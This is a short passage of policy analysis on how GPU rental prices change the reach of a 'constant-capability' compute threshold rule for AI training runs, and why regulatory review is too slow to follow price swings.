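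The constant-capability rule does not take compute prices into account, but the number of people it affects depends on them. A training run at the rule's 2028 threshold of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $43,000 at glut-level rental prices, which a university department could afford.

Officials would probably react too slowly for price swings to affect the threshold much. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rebounded within five months of their last low. If the Commission had begun drafting a delegated act at that low, it would hardly have finished before prices rebounded, and a review every two years could have missed both the fall and the rise.
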